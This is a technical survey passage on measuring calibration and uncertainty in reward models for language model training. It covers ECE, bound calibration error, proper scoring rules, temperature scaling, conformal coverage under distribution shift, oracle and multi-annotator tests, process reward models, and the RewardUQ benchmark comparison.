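Calibration concerns the size of probabilities and uncertainty estimates. Measures that use only the order of predictions cannot detect when these are too large or too small. A reward model is calibrated if the labeller prefers response A in about 80% of the comparisons where the model gives A a probability of 0.8, and likewise for every other probability.

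### Expected calibration error

Few comparisons share exactly the same predicted probability, so the usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), groups similar ones into bins. In each bin it compares the average prediction with the observed frequency, then averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |f_m − p_m|

Here n is the total number of comparisons, n_m is the number in bin m, f_m is the share of those in which the labeller preferred A, and p_m is the average predicted probability that the labeller prefers A in that bin.

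Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs. The table lists its probabilities for the response it favours.

| Average prediction | Pairs | Labeller agreed | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. This model is overconfident, because the labeller agrees with it less often than it predicts.

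### Counting each pair in both orders

Preference datasets usually store the preferred response first. If an evaluator computes the probability that the first response wins, the observed frequency is 1 in every bin, and even a perfectly calibrated model appears miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives its favoured response a probability of 0.8 in each of ten pairs, and the labeller chooses that response in eight of them. The evaluator then gets eight predictions of 0.8 and two of 0.2, all for responses that won, so the ECE is 0.32.

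*RewardUQ* avoids this by adding every pair a second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed. The ten pairs become 20 comparisons. Eight of the ten responses given a 0.8 probability of winning won, as did two of the ten given a probability of 0.2, so the ECE is zero.

Calibration can be measured on the favoured response alone, as in the table, with the same result as long as no bin extends across 0.5. Adding a swapped copy of each pair would create bins at 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05 with the same three gaps. The copies add no information, so 1,000 pairs still provide only 1,000 independent labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) stores every pair with the second item preferred, so its calibration plots cover only half of the probability scale.

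### Calibration of the bounds

*RewardUQ* also tests the lower and upper bounds on each preference probability. A lower bound is in error only if the observed frequency falls below it. The expected lower calibration error therefore bins comparisons by their lower bounds and counts only the violations:

ELCE = Σ (n_m / n) · max(l_m − f_m, 0)

where l_m is the average lower bound in the bin. The upper version replaces the gap with f_m − h_m, where h_m is the average upper bound.

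These two errors are always equal when each pair appears in both orders. A lower bound of 0.7 on the probability that A beats B implies an upper bound of 0.3 on the probability that B beats A. If A wins only 60% of such comparisons, B wins 40%, and both bounds are off by 0.1. *RewardUQ* reports this shared value as the expected bound calibration error (EBCE).

### Uninformative predictions can pass

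A model that assigns every pair a preference probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero whatever the labels are, because counting each pair in both orders makes the observed frequency 0.5. Bounds from 0 to 1 have an EBCE of zero, because no frequency can fall outside them.

If the bounds have zero width, both equal the prediction, so every gap in the ECE violates either the lower or the upper bound. The two bound errors are equal and add up to the ECE, so the EBCE is half the ECE. For the model in the table, the EBCE would be 0.035.

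*RewardUQ* uses the two measures to filter settings in its hyperparameter search. It keeps only those with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01, then picks the one with the best ranking score. A model that reports no uncertainty passes the filter if its ECE is below 0.02. The ranking score does not reliably exclude this model afterwards, because it can place the model above a cautious one with the same win rate. Bounds from 0 to 1 do fail at the ranking stage, because they make every prediction unconfident.

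EBCE is also little help in choosing β. Widening the bounds generally lowers EBCE, so it can set at most a minimum for β. That minimum is zero for a model with an ECE below 0.02.

### How the bins change the result

When each pair appears in both orders, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.5, so every model has an ECE of zero with a single bin. The same cancellation happens in the middle bin whenever the number of bins is odd. Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of pairs but gives its favoured response a probability of only 0.51. With 10 equal-width bins, these predictions fall between 0.5 and 0.6, and the ECE is 0.29. With 15 bins, they share the middle bin with their swapped copies, and the ECE is zero. *RewardUQ* reports that the predictions of smaller models concentrate around 0.5, where the number of bins matters most, but it does not state how many bins it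 uses.

More bins reduce such cancellation but increase the noise. The validation set in *RewardUQ* has about 1,000 pairs. If a perfectly calibrated model spread its predictions evenly over the bins, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.022 with 10 bins and 0.031 with 20. With zero-width bounds, the EBCE would be half as large, at 0.011 or 0.016, and both values are above the filter's limit of 0.01. Whether a setting passes may therefore depend partly on chance, or on bounds just wide enough to absorb the noise.

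### Scores that also reward information

The Brier score and the log score are older measures that need no bins. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The log score is the cross-entropy loss from training, computed on the evaluation data. Lower is better for both scores. They are also strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability.

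| Probability for the favoured response | Share right | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every pair | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 for every pair | 80% | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 for every pair | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 for half, 0.9 for half | 70% and 90% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.47 |

The uninformative model ties with the two best models on ECE and ranks ahead of the overconfident one, but it ranks last on the other two scores. Those scores also favour the model in the bottom row, which can distinguish easier pairs from harder ones.

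The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error, which measures how poorly the predictions separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones. For the overconfident model, the calibration error is (0.95 − 0.8)² = 0.0225 and the refinement error is 0.16. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) argue for proper scores on these grounds. They compared dozens of methods for correcting probabilities in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, and warn that ECE is so sensitive to design choices that two papers can reach contradictory conclusions about the same method.

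Proper scores also have drawbacks. A few wrong labels can dominate the log score, because a prediction of 0.999 that disagrees with the label adds 6.9 to it before averaging, compared with just under 1 for the Brier score. Noisy labels also limit how low either score can go, so results from different datasets are hard to compare.

Hahami and colleagues recommend training with the Brier score. They argue that the Bradley-Terry loss damages calibration by treating preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same hard label. However, the damage comes from the labels rather than the logarithm. The Brier score also pushes both predictions towards 1 if the dataset contains only the majority's choice, and the log score preserves the difference just as well if the dataset includes the share of annotators who chose each response.

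Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the ECE of public reward models on RewardBench 2. They applied a softmax to the rewards of four candidate responses to get each one's probability of being the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because a small error there can make the whole response wrong. The correlation must also depend on the scale of the rewards, since halving all of a model's rewards changes its ECE but not its accuracy.

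### Rescaling after training

Developers can correct the scale after training by fitting a simple function on held-out labels. Temperature scaling divides every margin by one number T before applying the logistic function. Platt scaling applies the logistic function to a·margin + b, with slope a and intercept b. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) fits both by minimising the log score on held-out data. In the table, the overconfident model's margin of 2.94 gives a probability of 0.95. Dividing the margin by T = 2.12 gives 1.39 and a probability of 0.8, which matches the share of comparisons the model gets right.

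For preference pairs, the intercept b causes a contradiction that a slope alone avoids. If b is 0.4, two responses with equal rewards would each be preferred to the other with probability 0.60.

Peng and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the reward margins of WildReward, their model trained on user feedback. They fitted a and b on half of RM-Bench's middle difficulty level and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. Because both halves come from the same benchmark, this result is no evidence that the correction would work on other data. A low ECE is also easy to achieve after rescaling. The model is right on about 78% of these pairs, so assigning every pair a confidence of 0.78 would give an ECE near zero.

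Isotonic regression fits any non-decreasing function instead of a logistic curve. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes it as more powerful but more prone to overfitting. For reward models, it can also produce probabilities that no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce. For example, the fitted function might turn a margin of 1 into a probability of 0.80 and a margin of 2 into 0.85. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each neighbouring pair then gets 0.80, which under Bradley-Terry implies 0.94 for the outer pair, not 0.85. Temperature scaling avoids this problem because it divides all the rewards by T.

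None of these corrections turns a single reward into a probability that the response is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that uses that need this probability, such as safety checks, require an additional calibration step. This step would require judgements of single responses, such as anchor labels, because preference pairs determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

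### Should every method be rescaled before comparison?

Dividing a method's rewards and uncertainty estimates by the same T changes neither the win rate nor which confidence bounds overlap, so the ranking score stays the same. A filter on the raw ECE can therefore reject a good setting for miscalibration that fitting one extra parameter, T, would correct. The overconfident model in the table has an ECE of 0.15 and fails *RewardUQ*'s filter, but after temperature scaling it would pass with the same ranking score.

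There are two reasons for caution. First, some developers will use a reward model as it comes, without labels of their own, so they depend on its raw calibration. Second, T depends on the dataset as well as the model. If 75% of people prefer a response, a probability of 0.75 is correct for individual human labels but looks underconfident on a benchmark whose creators have checked that the response is better. *RewardUQ* tunes T on UltraFeedback and reports results on RewardBench, so its T may not suit the test data.

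The fairest procedure is probably to fit one slope per method on the same held-out pairs, compare the rescaled methods on a different dataset, and report the raw figures too. If the rescaled rewards are then used in reinforcement learning, the KL coefficient τ should also be adjusted, because dividing the rewards by T while keeping τ fixed has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying τ by T.

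### Calibrated averages and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose a reward model assigns its favoured response a probability of 0.7 on both legal and programming questions, but people choose that response 60% of the time on legal questions and 80% on programming questions. If the two kinds of question are equally common, people choose the favoured response 70% of the time overall. This matches the model's probability, so the ECE is zero even though every probability is off by 0.1. Thies and colleagues illustrate such cancellation with forecasts of a 30% chance of rain that are too high under some conditions and too low under others.

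EBCE has the same weakness. Bounds of 0.6 and 0.8 contain the true probability for both kinds of question, while zero-width bounds at 0.7 contain it for neither. Both sets of bounds have an EBCE of zero because EBCE compares them only with the pooled frequency. Separate results for each topic would reveal the error in the zero-width bounds, but an evaluator has to know which topics to separate.

The Brier and log scores depend only on the final probability, so they are the same whether three ensemble members all give 0.5 or give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Good calibration of the average is therefore very weak evidence that the members disagree on the right pairs.

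### What conformal coverage promises

Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains its target value. Conformal methods, such as the one in UARM, use labelled calibration data to set interval widths that guarantee a chosen coverage.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new example are equally likely to have arisen in any order. Each example gets a score for how badly the prediction fits the actual outcome. With 999 calibration examples, the threshold for 90% coverage is the 900th smallest score. A new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the threshold. This holds even if the reward model is poor, although its intervals will then be wide.

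This is marginal coverage, an average over all prompts and responses. If everyday questions make up 90% of the data and legal questions 10%, coverage can average 90% while being 99% on the everyday questions and 9% on the legal ones. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains, the average is also taken over the random choice of calibration set. With a single set of 999 examples, coverage would usually be between 88% and 92%.

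Conditional coverage would guarantee 90% coverage for every individual response, which a penalty on uncertain rewards needs. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee this exactly from a finite sample without further assumptions. It uses a weaker version in which the threshold varies with features of the prompt. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proves that UARM's conditional coverage approaches the target as the calibration set grows, but only if the learned quantiles approach those of the true score distribution, which is much of what a user would want to test. The published results give prediction errors but not the share of scores that fell within the intervals.

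For preference pairs, the observable outcome is a label, and a conformal method can guarantee only a set of labels (A, B or both). *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) converts these sets into sets of plausible margins, which are unobservable. The method starts with label sets that miss the actual label in at most a fraction γ of cases. It then keeps every margin that would put the label inside the set with a probability of at least 1 − γ/α, where α is the fraction of true margins the method may miss.

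With γ = 0.02 and α = 0.1, the required probability is 0.8. If the label set contains only A, the method keeps all margins of at least 1.39 in A's favour. If it contains both labels, every margin remains possible. The guarantee holds because labels fall outside their sets at most 2% of the time on average, so at most 10% of pairs can have more than a 20% chance of this.

This reasoning applies to epistemic uncertainty about the margin, but it relies on the Bradley-Terry model. If the true preference probabilities differ from the model's by Δ on average, the limit on missed margins rises to α(1 + Δ/γ). A difference of 0.02 doubles it from 10% to 20%. Noisy labels also make the sets uninformative. If labellers choose the other response 20% of the time, at most a tenth of the pairs can have a single-label set without exceeding the 2% limit. The method rules out no margins for the rest.

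### When the policy leaves the calibration data behind

Optimisation breaks exchangeability because it changes which responses appear. Suppose 90% intervals miss the true quality of one response in ten, and the reward model overrates these missed responses so much that they get the top 10% of scores. The intervals still cover a randomly chosen response 90% of the time. With best-of-4 sampling, they cover the selected response only if all four candidates score below the top 10%, which happens 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With best-of-16, coverage falls to 19%.

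Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound on the resulting reward error, in which a coefficient amplifies the error on the training data as the policy moves away from that data. Severe shifts during policy optimisation may also make UARM's intervals less reliable, according to its own paper.

One remedy is to recalibrate regularly. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal thresholds to decide how many responses to sample for each prompt during training. Its guarantee applies to a fixed policy, so it periodically recalibrates on new responses from the current one. Its problems are in mathematics, science and programming, where a program can check the answers. For human preferences, people would have to judge new responses for each recalibration.

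Another remedy is to give more weight to calibration responses that the new policy is more likely to write. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the necessary probabilities are usually intractable for sequences, except with models that generate text one token at a time. Even with exact probabilities, a few responses receive nearly all the weight as the new policy diverges from the old one. If the weights are log-normally distributed, n calibration responses are equivalent to only about n·exp(−2·KL) unweighted ones, where KL is the new policy's divergence from the old one. At a divergence of 1, 999 responses are equivalent to about 135, and at a divergence of 3, to between two and three.

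The guarantee is much more secure when developers label or filter a fixed pool of responses, because a random sample from the pool is exchangeable with the rest. But it still applies only to the pool as a whole, so if an acquisition rule selects the most uncertain tenth, coverage within that tenth could be far below 90%.

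## Tests in which the right answer is known

Most of the measures above compare a reward model with one human label per pair, and a single label shows neither the true preference probability nor the size of the model's error. If the model gives response A a 0.7 probability of being preferred and the labeller chooses B, the model could still be right, since 30 labellers in 100 would choose B at that probability. The true probability could also be 0.2. Measuring the probability to within 0.1 for a closely contested pair takes about 100 labels. Researchers have therefore built tests where they know the true probability, can estimate it from repeated labels, or at least know how a sound uncertainty estimate should change.

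### An oracle in place of human labellers

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used a reward model to supply the truth. Their data were human choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post, with 92,858 comparisons for training. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained one reward model, the oracle, on all the human labels.
2. They drew new labels at random from the oracle's probabilities, so a probability of 0.7 for A produced the label A 70% of the time.
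3. They trained an ensemble on a subset of the comparisons with these new labels.
4. On each test comparison, they measured the variance of the members' probabilities and the ensemble's error, which was the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's probability.

The oracle's probabilities generate the labels, so they are the true probabilities within the experiment. Any gap between them and the ensemble's prediction is an error that more data could reduce, so the experiment tests epistemic uncertainty.

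Each member started from the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, and training adjusted the whole network. To make the members differ more, each trained on a random half of the comparisons. The rank correlation between variance and error rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42, the best result in the study. Increasing the language model's size from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters helped modestly, and training each member on only half the comparisons made no significant difference.

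The average predictions were still well calibrated against human labels, so checking calibration alone would not have revealed the problem. In the same study, using this variance to choose which comparisons to label did no better than choosing them at random.

A correlation of 0.36 means roughly that if we pick two comparisons at random, the one with the higher variance has the larger error 62% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, but the best attainable figure is well below 100% because an uncertainty estimate only describes how large the error is likely to be. Suppose the errors on two comparisons are normally distributed around zero with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. Even with the exact standard deviations, an estimator would pick the larger error only 70% of the time. Gleave and Irving note that the variance explains at most 13% of the variation in error, but no estimator could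 explain all of the remaining 87%.

The two measures also differ in scale. The KL divergence is about 0.02 between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 and about 0.04 between 0.8 and 0.9, although the gap is 0.1 in both cases. Two comparisons with the same variance can therefore have quite different expected errors. A better benchmark would report the correlation that a perfect estimator could reach with the same measures.

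### Why the ensemble knew so little about its errors

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They suggest that fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but that this also leaves the members little room to disagree. One remedy they suggest is to pretrain several smaller language models separately.

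They also extrapolate from the rising correlation to suggest that thousands of members might be enough. That seems optimistic, because extra members reduce only the noise in the estimated variance. If the members' outputs are normally distributed, the relative error of that estimate has already fallen from 100% with 3 members to 22% with 42.

Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models with the same pretraining share errors, which supports the explanation. But this finding concerns the errors, not how well an ensemble's spread tracks them. A direct test would repeat the oracle experiment with two ensembles of the same size and accuracy, one whose members were pretrained separately and one whose members share the same pretraining.

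Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, try to keep ensemble members different without pretraining each one separately. All the heads share one backbone, but each head adds the output of a small random network that stays fixed during training. Where the data determine the answer, the trainable part of each head can learn to cancel its random part. Elsewhere the random parts remain, and the heads disagree. This addresses the tendency of ensemble members to become nearly identical, but not errors in the shared backbone. The main experiments measure the accuracy of a weighted average of the heads, so they don't show whether the spread of the heads predicts errors any better.

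Using an oracle can also leave errors undetected. Suppose one summary contains an invented fact and 90% of people prefer the other. If neither the oracle nor the ensemble detects the invented fact, both may give each summary a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The experiment then records an error of zero and counts the ensemble's agreement as justified, although the ensemble's probability differs from the human preference rate by 0.4. This risk is considerable when the oracle resembles the tested model. Reward models that Gleave and Irving trained on all the labels agreed with human labellers on only 61 to 65% of test comparisons.

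An estimator could therefore do well on this test while missing the errors that matter most to people. But shared blind spots make the test easier, so they can't explain why the ensemble did badly. Its uncertainty estimates probably correlated even less with errors measured against human preferences.

### Reversing the labels

A simpler design changes the data with a known effect on label noise. For example, Sun and colleagues reversed a share of PURM's training labels. If people choose A with probability p and a share q of the labels is reversed, the probability that a label favours A becomes p + q(1 − 2p). The table shows the effect for p = 0.9. Its last column gives the overlap between the two reward distributions if both standard deviations stay at 1 and only the margin changes.

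| Labels reversed | Probability of A | Variance of the label | Bradley-Terry margin | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.09 | −2.20 | 0.55 |

A correct estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should follow the variance of the label, and PURM's did. But PURM measures uncertainty by the overlap between predicted reward distributions, and the last column follows the label variance even though the predicted standard deviations never change. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would also pass if we used p(1 − p) as its uncertainty, since its margins shrink to zero as the labels approach a coin flip. The test therefore can't show that learning a distribution added anything.

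Sun and colleagues also tested an ensemble of five ordinary reward models and a model with several heads, and found that neither followed the curve. They count this as a failure, but the ensemble's disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty. With enough data, the members of an ensemble trained with half the labels reversed should all predict 0.5 for every probability. The only reason to expect their disagreement to peak at that level of noise is that noisy labels slow down learning.

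If a test averages uncertainty over a whole dataset, an estimator could also pass by assigning the same value to every response. The model's overall error rate in training, for example, would rise and fall as required. Reversing labels only for one recognisable group, such as questions about cooking, would prevent this. The estimate should then rise for cooking and stay the same elsewhere.

### Unfamiliar text

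The usual test of epistemic uncertainty checks whether a model's estimates are higher on text unlike its training data than on text like it. This doesn't require the true rewards, only the assumption that uncertainty should be higher on unfamiliar text. Sun and colleagues used the chat category of RewardBench as the familiar text and compared it with the legal, Chinese and Japanese text mentioned earlier and two mathematics datasets. PURM's uncertainty was higher on all five than on the chat category, while the ensemble and the multi-head model gave similar values on all the datasets.

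This comparison used the average overlap between the reward distributions of responses within each dataset. If every response in a legal dataset were equally good and the model correctly gave them all the same reward distribution, the overlap would be 1, the highest possible uncertainty. A dataset of very good and very bad answers would get a low value. PURM ranked 96% of the familiar pairs correctly, which suggests that the rewards for those responses were well spread out. Part of the difference in uncertainty may therefore come from the mix of answers rather than from the model's lack of knowledge.

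Unfamiliarity is also a poor substitute for error. PURM's own accuracy on RewardBench makes this clear:

| Category | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% |
| Hard chat | 50.2% |
| Safety | 76.8% |
| Reasoning | 96.3% |

The reasoning category consists of mathematics and programming, and PURM was as accurate there as on ordinary chat. It was no better than chance on hard chat, which resembles the familiar data much more than reasoning does. An estimator that assigned high uncertainty to mathematics and low uncertainty to all conversation would pass the unfamiliar-data test, but a penalty based on it would reduce reliable rewards and leave the least reliable ones unchanged. Comparing uncertainty on chat and hard chat would be a more useful test.

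Lou and colleagues made the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar text much sharper. Their unfamiliar data were multiplications of random numbers, such as 233 × 6124, chosen because language models are bad at arithmetic. The familiar examples came from the model's own training set and were mostly long conversations. Both uncertainty measures, the predicted variance and the disagreement among three models, were higher for the multiplications.

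An estimator would pass this test if it counted digits, gave every short response a high uncertainty, or memorised the training set. In each of the three multiplications printed in the paper, the response is just a number, and it is correct. A reward model that could do arithmetic should therefore have low uncertainty about them.

They then ran a more informative test on 2,000 held-out prompts, discarding every response whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rose as the threshold fell. This result links uncertainty to mistakes, but the test again relies on one label per pair, and an estimator that only recognised easy pairs would also do well on it.

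### Several annotators for each pair

Datasets with several annotators per pair show directly where people disagree. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between an annotator's two ratings serves as the preference. Zhang and colleagues used both datasets to test whether reward models can separate pairs that split annotators from pairs on which they agree. This tests aleatoric uncertainty. A model can be certain that annotators are split, so an accurate estimator of purely epistemic uncertainty could fail the test.

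Most of the disagreement between annotators seems to reflect lasting differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements they examined. But errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Some annotators may have overlooked these errors, in which case more careful checking would have reduced the disagreement.

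A model can pass such a test by accident if it becomes less confident about everything. When Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model on every MultiPref vote instead of the majority's choice, its average probability for the response it favoured fell from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. But the average also fell on pairs with high agreement, from 0.79 to 0.67, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.13 to 0.09.

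The area under the ROC curve for telling split pairs from agreed ones depends only on how the pairs are ranked, so it avoids this mistake. On this measure, the models that predict a distribution of rewards beat standard reward models by 0.16. The comparison is convincing because its baseline is the margin of a standard reward model, but it doesn't show that the models recognise disagreement on new subjects. A model could learn that people tend to split when one answer is much longer than the other, and do well on any test set in which that is the most common cause of disagreement.

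Four votes are also only a rough guide to how divided people are. If 80% of people prefer A, four annotators will disagree 59% of the time. If people are evenly divided, all four will still agree 12.5% of the time. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a true probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.9. An estimator that knew these probabilities exactly would reach an area under the ROC curve of only 0.78 when tested on whether the four votes were split.

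The same votes could serve a test of epistemic uncertainty if evaluators corrected for this noise. Let f be the reward model's probability, v the share of votes for A, and n the number of annotators. Then

(f − v)² − v(1 − v)/(n − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of the squared error in f, provided the annotators are a random sample and vote independently. For one pair it is almost useless. With f = 0.7 and three of four votes for A, it gives −0.06, which can't be a squared error. Averaged over several hundred pairs, it becomes informative. An evaluator could sort the pairs by their epistemic uncertainty, divide them into groups and check whether the average rises from group to group.

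Few studies use the votes this way. Fang and colleagues, for example, train their anchor method on vote shares, but their main accuracy results come from benchmarks that record a single preferred answer.

### Steps of reasoning with measurable success rates

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. Many of these models estimate the probability that a language model will reach the correct final answer if it continues from that step. This probability has nothing to do with preferences, but it is useful for testing because researchers can measure it by having the language model continue from the same step as many times as they like and counting the correct final answers.

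The success count gives only an estimate of the true success rate. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models the uncertainty in that estimate with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The distribution starts with parameters a and b, and after k successes in N continuations they become a + k and b + N − k. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand (a = b = 1), 12 successes in 16 give a 95% range of 0.50 to 0.90 for the true rate. Even 16 successes in 16 leave a 5% chance that the true rate is below 0.84.

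Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared such success rates with the scores of existing process reward models and found that the scores were usually too high. Overestimation was worst on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, where the expected calibration error for one small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-7B, was 0.51. They reduced this error to 0.07 by retraining the scoring model's final layer to predict quantiles of the success rate.

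A low error can be almost meaningless when nearly every attempt fails. Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest model tested, solves 0.4% of AIME problems. After retraining, the Brier score for its solutions was 0.003, but predicting failure at every step would give a score of about 0.004 or less.

They also tested the lower quantiles by using them to set the number of attempts per problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching at least one success with 99% probability takes log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, which is 7 for p = 0.5 and 44 for p = 0.1. Their system uses the predicted 10% quantile as p, so it makes more attempts when the success rate is uncertain, up to 64. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it reached 62.2% accuracy with 36% of the attempts, compared with 64.4% when it always used 64. With the original scores, it stopped after about one attempt and gained nothing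 over a single try. This shows that overconfidence reduces accuracy, but using a cautious constant for p might have saved some attempts too.

### Separating uncertainty from chance in repeated outcomes

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, make uncertainty about the success rate part of the output. Their model, BetaPRM, predicts a beta distribution with mean μ and concentration κ, and its standard deviation serves as the uncertainty estimate:

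√( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

BetaPRM learns from the number of successes in 16 continuations of each step. If all steps with μ = 0.5 truly had a success rate of 0.5, the observed share of successes would have a standard deviation of 0.125. If their true rates instead varied with a standard deviation of 0.25, which corresponds to κ = 3, the standard deviation of the observed shares would rise to 0.27, and this extra spread is the evidence for κ. With only one continuation per step, the probability of success would be μ for any κ, so the data would contain no information about κ. The same is true of ordinary preference data, which have one label per pair.

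The learned κ describes the typical size of the model's prediction errors on training steps that it represents similarly. The loss does not ensure that κ decreases on problems unlike any in training, so a network could fit the counts well and still make wrong predictions with high confidence on those problems.

Li and colleagues mainly judge their uncertainty estimate by the accuracy of the final answers it helps select. When BetaPRM chose among 16 solutions to problems with images, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a standard process reward model. A second system used the uncertainty estimate to decide when to stop generating and which solutions to revise, which reduced the amount of generated text by up to 34%.

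To test how much κ contributes, they replaced the learned uncertainty with √(μ(1 − μ)). On one benchmark, MathVision, accuracy fell from 26.0% to 22.4% and the system generated more text. However, they computed the substitute from the standard model's scores, so the change affected the rewards as well as the uncertainty. Using BetaPRM's own μ in both versions would have isolated the effect of κ.

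Qiao and colleagues tested the rewards against measured success rates, again with 16 continuations per step. The table gives averages over four benchmarks and includes their own method, BayesianPRM.

| | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy when choosing among 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.209 | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.186 | 56.5% |

BetaPRM selected slightly better answers than the standard model, although its predicted success rates were less accurate. This is possible because selection depends only on how the model ranks the solutions. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between training runs, which was often around one percentage point on a single benchmark.

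BayesianPRM gives more weight to the ensemble members with lower rewards. Since most of the errors were overestimates, almost any downward correction would have improved the first two columns. The language model that produced the solutions answers about 30% of MathVision problems correctly, so assigning 0.3 to every step would give an ECE near zero there, compared with 0.21 for BayesianPRM.

The success rate also depends on which language model continues the solution. Qiao and colleagues split the total error into two parts. The first is the scoring model's error for the language model that produced its training data, and the second is the difference between that model's success rate and the current model's. If a strong model succeeds from some step 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, a score of 0.75 is 0.05 too low for the strong model and 0.45 too high for the weak one. The members of an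 ensemble trained on the strong model's results could agree almost perfectly on 0.8, so their disagreement would not reveal the error for the weak model. More continuations from the strong model would not reduce this error, because it is systematic.

The reported figures do not directly show whether steps with a wide predicted distribution have larger errors. The training set that Li and colleagues used records the outcomes of 16 continuations for every step, so a held-out part of it would be enough to test this. The correction for four annotators works equally well with n = 16, and the test would show whether κ predicts errors or merely accompanies better rewards.

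## What side-by-side comparisons have found

Most tests with known answers covered only one or two methods each. Broader comparisons have used ordinary preference labels, human ratings or simulated rewards. *RewardUQ* is the most direct comparison for reward models trained on preference pairs.

### The RewardUQ experiment

The team compared the ensemble of small heads, the ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout with DPO, and the Bayesian linear head. The experiment had three stages:

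1. For each method and backbone, they searched for the best settings by training on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and validating on about 1,000 more.
2. They trained each method on UltraFeedback, on the Skywork preference dataset (about 77,000 pairs) and on the preference data for the Tulu 3 language model (about 273,000 pairs).
3. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

Six of the ten backbones were general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other four, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, were Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

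No method had the best ranking score in every comparison, and the order changed with the backbone, its size and the training data. The starting backbone mattered most, and the Skywork backbones raised both the win rate and the confident true rate. The Bayesian head and the small heads keep the backbone frozen, so they depend entirely on the quality of its embeddings. They gained much from the Skywork backbones, but on the ordinary Qwen 3 models they fell behind the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the backbone during training.

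This finding is more reliable than the ranking of methods because it compares each method with itself at the same β. But 26 million preference pairs is more than 400 times the size of UltraFeedback, so the finding mainly shows that a backbone with far more preference training makes a better reward model. It doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates became better at identifying mistakes, because the ranking score rises with accuracy even when a model reports no uncertainty. Such a model scores 0.40 at a win rate of 0.8 and 0.62 at a win rate of 0.9.

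The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The Bayesian head may generally lead because reward models usually compute their score as a weighted sum of the embedding. If the Skywork models did so, a linear head could recover most of what they had learned. The small heads' advantage on UltraFeedback may come from tuning. The team chose settings for each combination of method and backbone on UltraFeedback and apparently reused them for the other two datasets. The small heads have three tuned settings and the Bayesian head has two, so the small heads may have been fitted more closely to UltraFeedback. The team did not test either explanation.

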